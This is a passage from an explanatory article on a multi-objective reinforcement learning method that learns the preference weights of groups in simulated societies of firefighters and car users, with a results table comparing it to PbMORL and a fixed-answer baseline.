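The researchers tested the method on two simulated societies. One has 15 people with five sets of weights, who judge how firefighters should balance professional practice against saving lives no matter what. The other has 28 people with 14 sets of weights, who judge a car's progress, safety and comfort. The comparison included the 2025 method, which learns from a fixed set of answers, and PbMORL, which uses answers to new questions but doesn't estimate anyone's weights, so the researchers matched people to evenly spaced weights afterwards. The largest loss in the table is the most a person with any choice of weights would lose by relying on the groups' policies.

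| Method | Firefighters: choices predicted | Firefighters: largest loss | Car: choices predicted | Car: largest loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed set of answers | 91.5% | 46.65 | 77.1% | 18.56 |
| PbMORL | 92.2% | 1.24 | 89.0% | 1.78 |
| New method | 96.8% | 0.17 | 90.8% | 1.52 |

Predicting choices accurately is not enough to train a good policy, as the first two rows for the firefighters show. Both methods predicted about 92% of the choices, but the policies trained on the fixed set of answers were useless. The reward functions learned from that set were accurate for behaviours like those in the data and wrong about others that the agent discovered during training. Asking questions about the agent's own behaviour, as MORAL also does, seems to prevent most of these errors.

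The new method found four of the five groups among the firefighters in eight of ten runs, and all five in the other two. Its policies were usually close to the Pareto front, but only 47% were exactly on it. Some groups with different weights ended up with the same policy.

Peter Vamplew, whose group introduced Deep Sea Treasure to show which policies weighted sums miss, is one of the authors, but no simulated person in these tests prefers such a policy. The researchers chose the simulated people's weights by finding which ones produced policies on the convex part of the front. Each person's true preference was therefore a weighted sum, so a method that could never find a policy like C would do no worse in these tests.

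Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that future versions should model non-linear preferences and preferences that change with the situation. The second idea is worth trying on the rail survey, because a traveller who wants to save time on a business trip may want to save money on a weekend shopping trip. One set of weights for that person would describe neither journey well.
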